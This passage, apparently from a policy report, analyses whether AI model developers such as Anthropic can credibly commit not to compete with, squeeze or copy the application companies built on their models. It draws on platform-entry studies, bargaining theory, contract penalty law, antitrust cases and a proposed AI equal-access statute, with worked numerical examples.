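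The broadest of these studies, *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026), covers 22 occasions between 2016 and 2021 when Apple launched an app or a phone feature that competed with outside apps. It compares the affected apps with similar ones in Google's app store. After Apple entered a market, about 22% fewer new rivals appeared in it, but the number of apps that left did not detectably change.

Effects varied widely around these averages, and many of the markets showed none. Apps in the affected markets collected new ratings faster on average, which suggests growing demand, but the benefit went to apps that differed from Apple's product and faded or reversed for the product's closest competitors. The share of outside apps that were free fell by 7.6 percentage points when Apple built a feature into the phone's operating system, but barely changed when Apple released a separate app that people had to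 choose. The share probably fell because a free built-in feature had taken the users who would not pay.

### Why the results differ

In *Friends or foes?*, a survey of the earlier studies, Zhu (2019) concludes that the motives for entry and its effects vary with the setting. Some of the variation comes from what the platform owner sells. Amazon offered the same item as the outside seller, so a shopper who bought from Amazon didn't need the outside seller. Google Photos and most of Apple's products differed from the apps they competed with, so both could attract users.

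Surprise also mattered. Google had largely stayed out of its developers' markets before 2015 and did not announce Google Photos in advance, so fear of competition had not yet driven photography developers away. Wen and Zhu studied developers who could anticipate Google's entry and found that they reduced their investment in the apps it threatened.

The studies also measured different responses, which could both occur in the same market. When a powerful new rival arrives, a company already in the market may release more updates, while a founder who was thinking of joining may choose another market. Foerderer and colleagues would have counted the first response as more innovation, and Leyden would have counted the second as less entry.

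Even for the same kind of product, a platform owner's entry can have different effects on different platforms. *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) found that Apple's new apps helped outside developers and encouraged innovation, while Google's reduced the number of people using outside developers' apps. The developers' alternatives matter as well. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite, 2024) found that after Apple launched its Files app in 2017, developers who sold only through Apple's store put more work into their threatened apps, while those who also sold on Google's platform shifted effort there. Outside developers barely responded when Microsoft and SanDisk launched apps on Apple's store, so they evidently saw competition from the platform's owner as different from competition with another large company.

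AI developers' entry is more like Apple's than Amazon's, because Claude Code and Cursor are different products even when both run on Claude. On Leyden's evidence, a company whose product does something Claude doesn't could gain from Anthropic's entry, while a company whose product closely resembles one of Anthropic's probably would not. Features inside a general assistant may have a larger effect than separate products, since users get them without choosing them. Founders of AI companies can no longer be surprised as the photography developers were, because Anthropic and Google have both warned that they may compete with their customers. The fall in new entrants is therefore more likely to recur in AI than the rise in updates.

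Apple doesn't charge an app's maker for each thing the app does, whereas the maker of an AI application pays the model developer for every request. The developer can therefore squeeze its customers through the token price, which the phone and retail studies did not test. But it also loses money directly when a customer's business shrinks.

### How easily customers can switch

Brookings argued in March 2026 that a refusal to supply a competitor can destroy that competitor only if it has no alternative supplier, and that application companies did have alternatives. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models had all recently become much better at programming, so a coding company that lost access to Claude could have rebuilt its product on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3. Some companies, including Lovable, already build their products to run on several developers' models.

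A customer can also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers or rent from a range of suppliers. Its developer can't later withdraw it or raise the price of running it. Brookings judged that GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, was similar to American models at coding and far cheaper. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, estimated an 80% chance that a startup seeking the firm's money was "using a Chinese open-source model". That is an investor's impression, and a startup may use such a model for simple tasks while still depending on Claude for difficult ones. Brookings added that programmers inside large companies made little use of these models.

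The trend has continued since then. OpenRouter gives customers access to many companies' models through one connection, which makes switching easy. The share of its traffic going to the Chinese developer DeepSeek doubled in the first half of 2026, according to Semafor, which also reported that open-weight models were rapidly catching up with the leading closed ones. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, so its figures probably overstate how readily others would. Open-weight models also still trail the leading closed ones, and a company whose rivals use the best model available may not be able to accept a weaker one.

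Open-weight models could become harder to obtain. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American policymakers about the dangers of powerful open-weight models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported in July 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that these models are harder to keep safe because their developers cannot revoke access or update the safeguards after release. He may be right about safety, but a customer that fears losing its supplier would value a model because nobody can revoke access to it. OpenAI publishes an open model itself and said that it supports openness within a national framework. The US Treasury secretary said that models from China should meet the same standards as American ones. Supporters of open models fear that such rules could restrict even independently developed models, which would benefit companies that sell closed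 ones.

A few customers can go further and train their own model, as Cursor did with Composer, but most cannot. Brookings notes that even Apple, despite its wealth, chose to use Google's models instead of paying to develop a leading model itself. A customer can train a smaller model for a narrow task at much lower cost, though the developers' terms limit the use of their models' answers to train it.

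A company that has tailored its product to one model needs time to adapt it to another, and Windsurf had only days. A company that uses models from several developers from the start does some of that work early. It has to test more and tailor its product less to each model, but it can credibly threaten to leave a developer.

The threat also depends on the other developers. Brookings points out that there are only a few and that all are moving into the same business markets. If a coding company switched from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, to OpenAI, which makes Codex, OpenAI might welcome the revenue, especially while it is trying to catch up with Anthropic among business customers. But it would have the same conflict of interest as Anthropic.

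Switching protects customers much better against foreclosure than against the other two harms. A customer that receives slow answers or pays too much can take its requests elsewhere, and a developer that expects this has reason to treat it fairly. But if the developer launches a rival product, the customer has to compete with that product whichever model it uses. Switching may even make the developer's product more attractive to users, because the customer has given up the model they preferred.

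A customer also cannot take back what a developer has already learned from it. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said on television in mid-2026 that companies were "livid" at paying for tokens while handing over their intellectual property. Will Wilson, chief executive of the software-testing startup Antithesis, told Semafor that companies had to use the developers' products "to stay in the race" and that sending their intellectual property to a possible rival was very uncomfortable, though he said he was not scared of Anthropic. Developers also send engineers to help large customers use their models, and those engineers come back knowing how the customers' businesses work. A customer can avoid most of this exposure by running an open-weight model on its own computers, if the model is good enough for the job.

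## The view that a contract can bind the developer

Supporters of a binding pledge want a contract that makes the developer pay if it breaks its promise, so that they don't have to rely on its continuing self-interest. No model developer has publicly signed such a contract, so the case for one comes from economic theory and from how courts have treated similar promises in other industries.

### Why a company might want to bind itself

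The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), how people can gain by giving up some of their freedom. For example, a buyer might be willing to pay up to $20,000 for a house but want it for $16,000. He can insist that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

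A company can make its promises more credible by letting others sue it for breaking them. Schelling noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. In Farrell and Katz's model, a platform owner loses money because it cannot commit not to squeeze independent companies. If a developer let its customers sue over a pledge not to compete with them, they might invest more in products built on its model, and it would sell more tokens.

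Commitments can also fail. In Schelling's example, the seller could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet, so the buyer might do better to bet with many people, because buying them all off would cost more. Visible loopholes weaken a commitment because the other side expects the promiser to use them. When nobody can observe whether someone has kept a promise, the parties may have to base it on something they can observe, even if they care about something else.

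Reputation can give a company reason to keep a promise that no court will enforce. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when it does. They assumed that managers care only about money, that no court enforces contracts, and that if a company cheats one customer on quality, all the others find out and never again pay it for more than the minimum quality. Even then, a company whose prices only just cover its costs will cheat, because the sales it loses would have earned it nothing. It keeps its promise only if its continuing profit from honest sales is worth more today than the one-off gain from cheating. At an interest rate of 5%, a company gains by cheating if a year of cheating earns more than 21 times a year's honest profit. A developer that doubted its profits would last, and therefore discounted them at 25% a year, would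 cheat for anything more than five times a year's honest profit.

This result weakens the argument that competition between developers will keep them honest. If models become interchangeable and API prices fall to cost, customers can leave easily, but the developer loses little when they do. Spending on computing may not make the developer's promise much more credible either. Klein and Leffler found that investments support a promise only if the company could not recover them by leaving the business. A developer that lost its API customers could use much of its computing capacity for its own products or rent it out.

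A company can also put something valuable at risk when it makes the promise. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, called these valuables hostages and examined how they support trade between companies. A developer could deposit money with an independent holder and lose the deposit if it broke its promise. The holder should not be a customer, because a customer who stood to receive a large deposit might be too quick to see a breach.

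### When keeping a promise pays

A single inequality brings these ideas together. Let G be the profit a developer would gain by breaking a promise, q the chance that customers detect the breach, D the damages it would then pay, and V the value of the business it would then lose. The developer receives G whether or not anyone notices, and it loses D + V with probability q. If it cares only about money, it keeps the promise when

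G ≤ q(D + V)

The damages must therefore be at least G/q − V.

Suppose a developer has promised to stay out of the market for contract-review software, which checks legal agreements for risky terms. The figures in the table are invented, and each is a total in today's money.

| | G | q | V | Smallest D that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $900m | 0.6 | $750m | $750m |
| Better detection | $900m | 0.9 | $750m | $250m |
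| Fewer customers would leave | $900m | 0.6 | $300m | $1,200m |
| The market doubles | $1,800m | 0.6 | $750m | $2,250m |

In the starting case, reputation alone doesn't deter the developer from competing, because it would gain $900 million and expects to lose only $450 million in business (0.6 × $750 million). Damages of $750 million would raise the expected loss to $900 million, just offsetting the gain.

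If an outside auditor raised the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.9, the developer could make its promise just as believable with $250 million in damages at stake instead of $750 million. It would therefore have good reason to pay for the audit itself. But an audit without damages would not be enough here, because the developer would lose only $750 million of business even if customers were certain to discover the breach. Several developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accepted independent audits as part of safety commitments made at the White House in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes an arrangement that relies on self-regulation. If a commitment is only morally binding, a developer that breaks it owes no damages, so D is zero.

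V might fall from $750 million to $300 million if customers had tailored their products so closely to the model that few could leave, or if leaving gained them little because every other developer had entered the same market. The damages would then have to rise to $1,200 million. Damages that were adequate when the contract was signed can become too small as customers grow more dependent on the developer.

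Growth in the market has an even larger effect. When G doubles, the damages have to triple, because the value of the lost business does not grow with it. Anyone who had set damages for a coding pledge at the end of 2024 would probably have chosen a sum that was soon trivial next to Claude Code's revenue.

The developers' standard terms cap damages at a year's fees or less, which is far less than this promise needs. If the makers of contract-review software together paid the developer $200 million a year, a 12-month cap would limit damages to $200 million. The expected cost of a breach would then be 0.6 × $950 million, or $570 million, and the developer would still gain by breaking the promise.

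The inequality's simplifications mostly make the promise look more credible than it is. It uses the same q for damages and lost business, although customers may leave on suspicion while a court will require proof. It also ignores the cost of a lawsuit and the years it may take. V depends on publicity, since other customers cannot punish the breach of a promise they never heard about, so a pledge in a confidential contract with one large customer is weaker than the same pledge made to everyone.

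### A draft pledge, clause by clause

Suppose the developer offers the makers of contract-review software all three kinds of pledge, on entry, access and data, in one contract. Nine clauses would do the most to hold the developer to those pledges.

A vague market definition would let the developer enter the market without admitting it. For example, a general assistant can review a legal contract with or without a plug-in. Schelling wrote that a threat has to be tied to visible acts, and the same is true of this promise. The clause could forbid the developer from advertising a contract-review product, charging separately for one or assigning a sales team to it, but still allow the developer to improve the underlying model. The developer would give up the profits of that market and face some awkward decisions about features. Its customers would still risk losing their users to a general assistant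 that gradually became good enough at contract review.

The pledge must last long enough for customers to earn back what they invest. But a 15-year term would require the developer to put a price on a market that nobody can foresee, and it would be harder to defend under competition law. A three-year term that renews every year would keep customers protected for the next three years until the developer gave notice that it would not renew. The drawback for the developer is that it must decide three years ahead whether to enter its customers' market.

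A weaker clause could cover neighbouring markets, such as legal research, by requiring the developer to give six months' public notice before launching a product there. This would give customers time to change their products before they faced a new rival. But the notice would also alert other developers, who might launch first. Customers might also invest less in the threatened product, as the app developers in Wen and Zhu's study did, though they would waste less money.

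An equal-access clause protects customers in any market where the developer already competes with them. It should cover speed, usage limits, price and the date on which customers receive each new model. For price, the contract could require the developer's own product to be profitable when its use of the model is charged at the API's list price. A product that sells for $40 a month would fail this test if the average subscriber used $60 worth of tokens at list price, even if the computing cost the developer only $30. The developer could no longer sell its own products cheaply while building an audience, or reserve scarce capacity for them. It would probably insist on an exception for testing unreleased models, which the contract should limit to a fixed number of weeks.

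The data firewall would have to go further than the standard terms and cover token counts and billing records. It should also stop engineers who have worked inside a customer's business from moving directly to a team building a rival product. The developer would lose information that could improve its products, and it might need duplicate staff. Breaches would be hard to prove. If copying a customer's idea were worth $50 million and the customer had a one in ten chance of proving it, D and V together would have to reach $500 million to deter it.

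A change-of-control clause has to deal with a sale of either company. If another company bought the developer, or only the division that made the promise, the pledge should pass to the buyer, though this might lower the sale price. If a rival developer bought the customer, the pledge could end, but only perhaps six months after the sale closed, so that the customer had time to switch to another model. Such a clause would have protected Windsurf, but it would oblige the developer to supply a rival's subsidiary for a few months.

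Outside audits raise q, but in addition to charging a fee, the auditor would see launch schedules, internal prices and the allocation of computing capacity, all of which would be valuable to a competitor. An auditor the developer could dismiss might also hesitate to report bad news, so the contract should let someone else choose the auditor and fix the fee in advance.

The damages clause has to override the usual cap on damages and exclusion of lost profits. The clause could also require the developer to place money with an independent escrow holder, who would pay customers if an arbitrator found a breach. That would spare small companies a long lawsuit against a much richer opponent. If the developer could earn five percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere, a $750 million deposit would cost it $37.5 million a year. The developer could reduce this cost by buying a bank guarantee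 instead.

The last clause would prevent the developer from changing the pledge on its own. It would also have to limit the right to end the agreement, since a developer that can terminate a contract on 30 days' notice can escape the pledge without amending it. Changes could require the consent of customers who account for two-thirds of the spending under the pledge. As with Schelling's many bets, it would then be expensive for the developer to buy its way out. The developer would lose flexibility, and a few large customers might block a change that nearly everyone else wanted.

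A developer unwilling to accept all of this at once could begin with less. Schelling described two parties who each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Each may be tempted to cheat once the other has paid, but if they divide the money into many small payments, neither risks more than one small payment at a time. A developer could start with a one-year equal-access pledge for a single model, and customers could commit more spending each time it kept a promise. Long spending commitments would give the developer the secure income it lacks. They would also make customers less able to leave, which lowers V, so the damages should rise with the commitments.

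### Why courts may refuse to enforce large damages

American courts enforce liquidated damages, a sum the parties agree on in advance as an estimate of the loss from a breach. They refuse to enforce a penalty, which is a sum set to deter or punish a breach. This is a serious problem for a pledge that relies on damages to deter the developer from breaking it.

Judge Richard Posner described the problem in *Lake River Corp. v. Carborundum Co.* (1985). Lake River had bought an $89,000 bagging system to pack Carborundum's abrasive powder, which steelmakers used. Carborundum guaranteed to ship Lake River at least 22,500 tons over three years and to pay the full rate on any shortfall. Demand for steel collapsed, Carborundum shipped only 12,000 tons, and Lake River claimed the remaining $241,000.

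The court held that the clause was a penalty. Lake River saved most of the cost of bagging the powder that Carborundum did not ship, but the formula did not subtract this saving, so it always gave Lake River more than it had lost. If Carborundum had broken the contract before shipping anything, Lake River would have gained $444,000 from a deal on which it expected to make $107,000.

Posner did not much like the rule he was applying. He wrote that a company's willingness to accept a penalty makes its promise credible, and that some valuable contracts might not be made without one. He also found it odd for courts to protect large corporations from their own bargains. But Illinois law governed the case, and it required the agreed sum to be a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to measure after a breach. In doubtful cases, Illinois courts treated the sum as a penalty. Courts applying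 California or English law might treat a pledge more leniently, so the developer and its customers would need to choose the governing law carefully.

The usual defence of the rule is that some breaches do more good than harm. In Posner's example, a breach costs the victim $12,000 and earns the party that breaches $20,000. Damages of $12,000 would leave the victim no worse off and the breaching party $8,000 better off, while a $25,000 penalty would prevent the breach. By this reasoning, a developer whose product earned it $900 million and cost its customers $500 million should enter the market and compensate them.

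That defence depends on the victim always discovering the breach. If the chance of discovery were 0.6, damages of $12,000 would cost the party in breach only $7,200 on average, so it would profit from a breach that earned it $8,000 and did $12,000 of harm. Damages would have to rise to $20,000 to make up for undetected breaches, but a court might well call that a penalty. The rule against penalties therefore most weakens promises whose breach is hard to detect, such as data firewalls and equal speed.

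In the table's starting case, the developer needed to risk $750 million in damages. If a reasonable estimate of the customers' losses came to only $500 million, a court might not enforce the larger sum. With damages of $500 million, the expected cost of a breach is 0.6 × $1,250 million, or $750 million, which is less than the $900 million gain, so the pledge fails. It holds if the chance of detection is at least 0.72, because 0.72 × $1,250 million is $900 million. Better detection can therefore partly make up for the limits courts place on damages, and a pledge that looks strong enough on paper may still need an audit to be credible.

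The damages clause should also avoid Lake River's mistakes by distinguishing a week of slow answers from the launch of a rival product, and by subtracting what the customer saves. If the breach cost a customer $10 million in sales but saved it $4 million in token fees, the estimate should be $6 million. Calling the money an escrow deposit would probably not make an excessive sum enforceable, since a court could ask whether forfeiting the deposit was a penalty.

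Lake River had held its own hostage, 500 tons of Carborundum's powder worth $269,000, until it was paid. The court found that Lake River had no right to keep the powder, because Carborundum had already paid for all the work done. A customer that withheld its token fees because it suspected a breach could also be found to have no right to do so, and the developer might cut off its access. With escrow, both sides agree at the outset who holds the money and when it changes hands.

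Customers could instead ask a court to order the developer to withdraw its product. Such an order would deter a developer more than most sums of money, but courts usually grant one only when damages would be inadequate, and many users might depend on the product by the time a court ruled. The contract could also allow the developer to enter the market if it first paid a fixed fee. The fee would look more like a price than a penalty, although a court might still treat it as a penalty.

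### How competition law limits a pledge

Competition law is a greater threat to a non-entry pledge than the rule against penalties, because it can make the pledge itself illegal. Companies that divide markets between them deprive buyers of a choice, and American law treats a bare agreement to divide markets as illegal without requiring proof of harm.

A supplier's promise not to compete with its customer may violate antitrust law. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia, Inc.* (1990), the publisher Harcourt Brace Jovanovich (HBJ) had given BRG an exclusive licence to sell its bar exam courses in Georgia. HBJ agreed not to compete in Georgia, and BRG agreed not to compete with HBJ anywhere else. HBJ received $100 per student and 40% of revenue above $350. BRG immediately raised the price of its course. The two companies had once competed in Georgia, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that agreements to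 reserve separate markets are anticompetitive even if the parties never shared a market.

This case should worry application customers. HBJ, like a model developer, supplied something its partner needed, took a share of the proceeds and promised to stay out of the partner's market. Anthropic's standard terms already forbid customers to build products that compete with its own. If Anthropic also promised to stay out of a customer's market, each side would have agreed to leave the other's business alone, much as HBJ and BRG did. A developer making a non-entry pledge would be wise to drop its own ban on competition for the customers who receive the pledge.

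A developer's pledge could differ from HBJ's agreement with BRG in two ways. BRG had an exclusive licence, whereas a pledge to every maker of contract-review software would leave them competing with one another and with any developer that had made no promise. HBJ also took a share of BRG's revenue, so it gained when BRG charged students more. A developer that charges by the token gains when customers use its model more, which is a reason not to replace token fees with a share of customers' revenue.

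The pledge's best defence would be that it is an ancillary restraint, meaning a limited restriction that helps a legitimate deal work. Someone who buys a bakery may reasonably ask the seller not to open another one across the street for a few years. Similarly, a customer could argue that it would not spend heavily on a product for one developer's model without some protection from competition by that developer. The argument is much stronger for a narrow market and a short term than for a promise never to sell anything to lawyers. It is weakest when the developer already sells a competing product and agrees to withdraw it, because users then lose a choice.

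European law reaches a similar position through different rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, such as agreements to share markets. A restriction may still be lawful if a legitimate deal could not work without it and it goes no further than necessary. An agreement can also qualify for an exemption if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than those benefits require and leaves enough competition in place. A developer would largely have to judge for itself whether its agreement meets these conditions. When Dario Amodei sought an American antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on slowing AI development, Constantin (2026) noted in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that "Europe has nobody to ask".

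A developer might try to avoid the problem by announcing a policy instead of signing a contract. The American ban on dividing markets applies to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to stay out of legal software faces less legal risk, but its customers may have nothing to enforce. If several developers made similar announcements, the risk would return, because a court might infer an agreement. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The suit may fail, but lawyers will take it into account if someone proposes that three developers publish matching pledges.

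Equal-access and data pledges carry much less of this risk because they don't keep anyone out of a market. A customer that wants a contract it can rely on might do better to focus on these pledges and accept a notice period instead of a ban on entry.

### Charters and vetoes

A signed contract still binds a company after its directors change. New directors cannot cancel it, but they can break it and pay the damages. They have much more freedom with a policy that the company has merely announced, as the developers showed when they revised their safety policies. Customers might therefore want a commitment that the developer's managers cannot easily reverse, such as a provision in the company's charter or a veto for an independent body.

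A commitment can be stronger if changing it takes time. Schelling described an agent whose board has authorised him to pay at most $16,000 for a house. If the directors cannot meet again for months, the seller has to take the limit seriously. A charter provision works in a similar way, because Delaware companies, including Anthropic, generally need a board decision and a stockholder vote to amend their charters. But if Anthropic's board and its founders, who hold a majority of the votes, both wanted to enter a customer's market, the provision would only slow them down.

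Customers would also struggle to enforce a charter. A customer that owned no shares would usually have no right to sue over it, because a charter governs relations within the company. Even if a stockholder sued successfully, the customer would not receive damages for its lost business.

| | Who could undo it | Who could enforce it | What a customer would receive after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
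| Announced policy | Managers or the board | Usually nobody | Usually nothing |
| Contract | Developer and customers together | Customers | Damages, within legal limits |
| Charter provision | Board and stockholders | Mainly stockholders | Usually nothing |
| Independent veto | Depends on how the founders design it | The body that holds the veto | Nothing, unless a contract adds it |

A veto could stop a breach before it happened. The developer would issue a special share to an independent body and would need that body's consent to launch a product in a named market or change the pledge. Anthropic has shown that a company can divide control in such detail. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company's filing creates five classes of common stock and puts only one on sale. According to Anthropic, employees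 will hold a class that carries votes only on limited matters and has no economic rights. A share that carried a veto over one kind of decision would not be very different.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust may not be well suited to hold such a veto. Apart from choosing directors, it has no vote on most matters that go to stockholders. Its trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and they might reasonably think it more important for Anthropic to earn money for safety research than to stay out of legal software.

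The trust's own protection also shows that a veto is hard to judge from outside. The pseudonymous blogger loops explained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that, under the charter in force before the public offering, nobody could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shares. The trust agreement is not public, but loops presumes that it lets a large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Customers would need to see every way around a veto before they relied on it.

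The companies that build on a model should not hold the veto themselves. If the makers of contract-review software could jointly decide whether Anthropic was allowed to compete with them, they would look much like a cartel keeping out a new rival. An independent holder would avoid this problem, but it would need money and staff to investigate proposed launches, and its members would need some reason to resist a developer eager to sell a product its users wanted. Schelling imagined institutions whose business depended on a reputation for never renegotiating. A company that held vetoes for many developers might acquire such a reputation, but no such company exists, and the first developer to appoint a veto holder would be asking customers to trust a body with no track record.

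## The view that the law should require equal access

A contract binds only a developer that signs it, and most customers lack the bargaining power to demand one. A law could require every developer to treat its customers equally, and it could set fines high enough to deter violations, whereas courts may refuse to enforce contract penalties that high. The most detailed proposal is *AI Neutrality* (2026), by Ramzanali and Rajan of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. It would let developers compete with their customers but forbid them to discriminate unreasonably among customers in similar positions, and it would count the developer's own products as customers.

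English courts imposed a similar duty on innkeepers in the fourteenth century, and American law later extended it to railways and telephone companies. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that AI models are now essential infrastructure too. Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, in 2015, when it banned broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful internet traffic. He and Ramzanali object to a developer using its control of a model to hold back products that compete with its own, but not to the developer offering products such as Claude Code.

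### What the proposed rule would require

Ramzanali and Rajan's proposal includes a draft statute whose central ban comes from the Communications Act of 1934. A developer could not discriminate unreasonably in its prices, including discounts and free trials, or in access, speed, usage limits, reliability or the versions of a model it offers. It could still charge more for a faster tier of service, but it could not favour some buyers within the same tier, as the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* explains.

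The rule would also cover customers in which the developer has invested. OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, the legal software company, so OpenAI gains if Harvey does better than other legal startups that use OpenAI's models. Ramzanali and Rajan offer no evidence that OpenAI has favoured Harvey, but they point out that no law would stop OpenAI from doing so.

The draft adds narrower bans. A developer could not put its own products first when computing capacity is short. It could not charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once. It could not use non-public business information from a customer's application to compete with that application. That ban would probably cover token counts, which the developers' standard terms leave out. The developer would also have to publish its prices, its discounts, and its policies on refusing service and on who gets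 priority.

A developer could still refuse to serve companies controlled by a foreign adversary or named on government security lists. It could also obey court orders and act against fraud, illegal activity and security incidents. The draft makes no exception for a customer that a rival developer is about to buy, and Ramzanali and Rajan write that Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under their rule. They don't settle whether OpenAI would be "similarly situated" to a startup if it asked to buy access to Claude.

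They also leave the choice of enforcer to Congress, which could pick the FCC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a new digital regulator. Congress could also let state attorneys general and private companies sue. The FTC could try to make a similar rule without Congress, but they expect that to end in litigation, as two other recent agency rules did. In 2024 a federal court in Texas struck down an FTC ban on most non-compete clauses in employment contracts because the agency had no power to issue it. In January 2025 an appeals court struck down the FCC's latest broadband rules on similar grounds.

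Lawmakers would need to fix some of the draft's wording. Its definition of a foundation model includes any component that uses statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs, so it would cover a spam filter. The draft sets no minimum company size, so a startup with five employees would have the same duties as Google. Its ban on bundling a model with any product "not required" to provide it could outlaw Claude Code, which the draft's supporters want to allow. Ramzanali and Rajan present the text as a blueprint, and lawmakers could make these changes without giving up the main idea.

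### Why American antitrust law offers little help

A customer that loses access can already sue under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation, but it must prove that the developer has monopoly power. Menlo estimates that Anthropic has 40% of enterprise spending, well below the share at which American courts usually find such power. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that AI may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for a few months after releasing a major model. A few months of such power could do real damage to a startup, but courts usually look for power that lasts.

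Antitrust law seldom requires even a monopolist to supply its rivals. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a New York law firm that bought telephone service from one of Verizon's rivals sued Verizon. Telecommunications law required Verizon to share its network with those rivals, and the firm claimed that Verizon had deliberately handled their orders badly. The Supreme Court dismissed the antitrust claim. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage investment, requires judges to set prices, and makes competitors negotiate with each other, which may help them collude.

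The Court left room for an exception based on *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The company ended the arrangement and then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price, which suggested that it would give up income to hurt the rival. A developer that stopped selling to a coding company at list price would resemble the ski company more than Verizon, because it too would be ending sales it had chosen to begin. But the exception is narrow, and the developer could defend its refusal by saying it was short of computing capacity.

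Customers have even less protection against a margin squeeze. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), AT&T sold broadband connections wholesale to independent internet providers and also sold internet service directly to homes. The providers complained that the gap between the two prices was too small for them to survive. The Supreme Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to supply them, so it could set the wholesale price as it liked. Its retail price was lawful unless it was below cost and AT&T was likely to recover the losses later by charging more. If both prices were lawful, the providers could not challenge the gap between them. Brookings supports the Vanderbilt proposal largely because it sees little hope of equal access under current antitrust law.

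### How European law differs

The EU's Court of Justice took the opposite view of squeezes in *TeliaSonera* (2011). TeliaSonera, a Swedish telephone company, sold broadband access to other providers and competed with them for households. The court ruled that a squeeze can be an abuse of a dominant position even if each price is lawful on its own and the company has no legal duty to sell wholesale.

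The test for a margin squeeze is whether the dominant company's own retail business could make a profit if it paid the wholesale price that rivals pay. The test normally uses the dominant company's costs, so it does not protect inefficient rivals. If the wholesale price is higher than the retail price, the squeeze will probably exclude competitors. If the retail price is slightly higher, the authority has to show that the small gap makes it harder for rivals to compete. The company may defend its pricing by showing that the benefits to consumers outweigh the harm.

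European law also restricts refusals to deal more tightly. In a 2025 case about Android Auto, Google's software for cars, the Court of Justice held that a dominant company that had built a platform for outsiders could abuse its position by refusing to let a particular app work with the platform, even if the app could survive without it. An API is also built for outsiders, so a customer could make a similar argument about a model.

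These rules apply only to dominant companies. EU courts generally presume dominance at a market share of 50% and rarely find it below 40%. Menlo's figure for Anthropic covers American enterprises, so it doesn't show whether any developer is dominant in Europe.

### A squeeze in numbers

Suppose a developer sells a coding subscription for $200 a month to users whose monthly requests would cost a rival $500 at API prices. Both companies also spend $30 a month per user on support and other software. If the rival matched the $200 price, it would lose $330 per user each month.

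The developer's own result depends on its computing costs. The table uses two possibilities, the 48% of revenue that Anthropic recently spent and a lower figure of 30%.

| Per user, per month | Computing costs 48% of the API price | Computing costs 30% of the API price |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's computing cost | $240 | $150 |
| Developer's actual result | $70 loss | $20 profit |
| Developer's result if its product paid the API price | $330 loss | $330 loss |

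The European test uses the bottom row, so a dominant developer would have to justify a squeeze in both cases. An American court would use the middle row. At 30% the developer makes a profit, so the rival has no claim, even though the rival would lose $330 if it matched the price. At 48% the developer is selling below cost, but the rival would still have to prove that the developer could recoup its losses.

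The example's prices are realistic for a heavy user. OpenAI introduced a $200 monthly plan in December 2024, and Anthropic followed in April 2025. At the September 2026 list price of Claude Fable 5.1, a ten-round repair like the one described earlier costs $4, so $500 would pay for 125 repairs a month, or about six each working day. With discounts for text the model has already processed, $500 would cover about 13 repairs a day if four-fifths of the text sent cost a tenth of the usual price. Many professional programmers could do that many, but an occasional user would do far fewer.

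That matters because a flat subscription pools heavy and light users. If a quarter of the subscribers used $500 worth of requests and the rest used $60, the average would be $170. With the $30 of other costs, the total would be $200, and the developer would just pass the European test. But a rival that attracted only professionals would still pay $500 for each of them.

### What a rule must say about internal prices

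Ramzanali and Rajan's draft treats the developer's own product as a customer but has no rule for setting what to charge it. Suppose the developer recorded an internal charge of $500 for each heavy user. Its coding division would report a $330 loss on each, and its API division would report higher revenue, but the company would have the same amount of money as before. It could truthfully say that everyone paid the same price and still sell the subscription for $200.

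An equal-access rule therefore has to require the product to cover the internal charge, as the profitability clause in the draft pledge did. It also has to specify whose usage counts. Averaging over all subscribers suits a product with many light users, while testing heavy users separately protects specialist rivals. The rule should use the API price that a comparable rival pays after discounts, and it should limit how long a launch offer can run at a loss.

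A developer that failed the test for heavy users could pass it by raising the subscription to $530, which would hurt those users. It could also cut the API price of their requests to $170, or limit each subscriber to $170 worth of requests.

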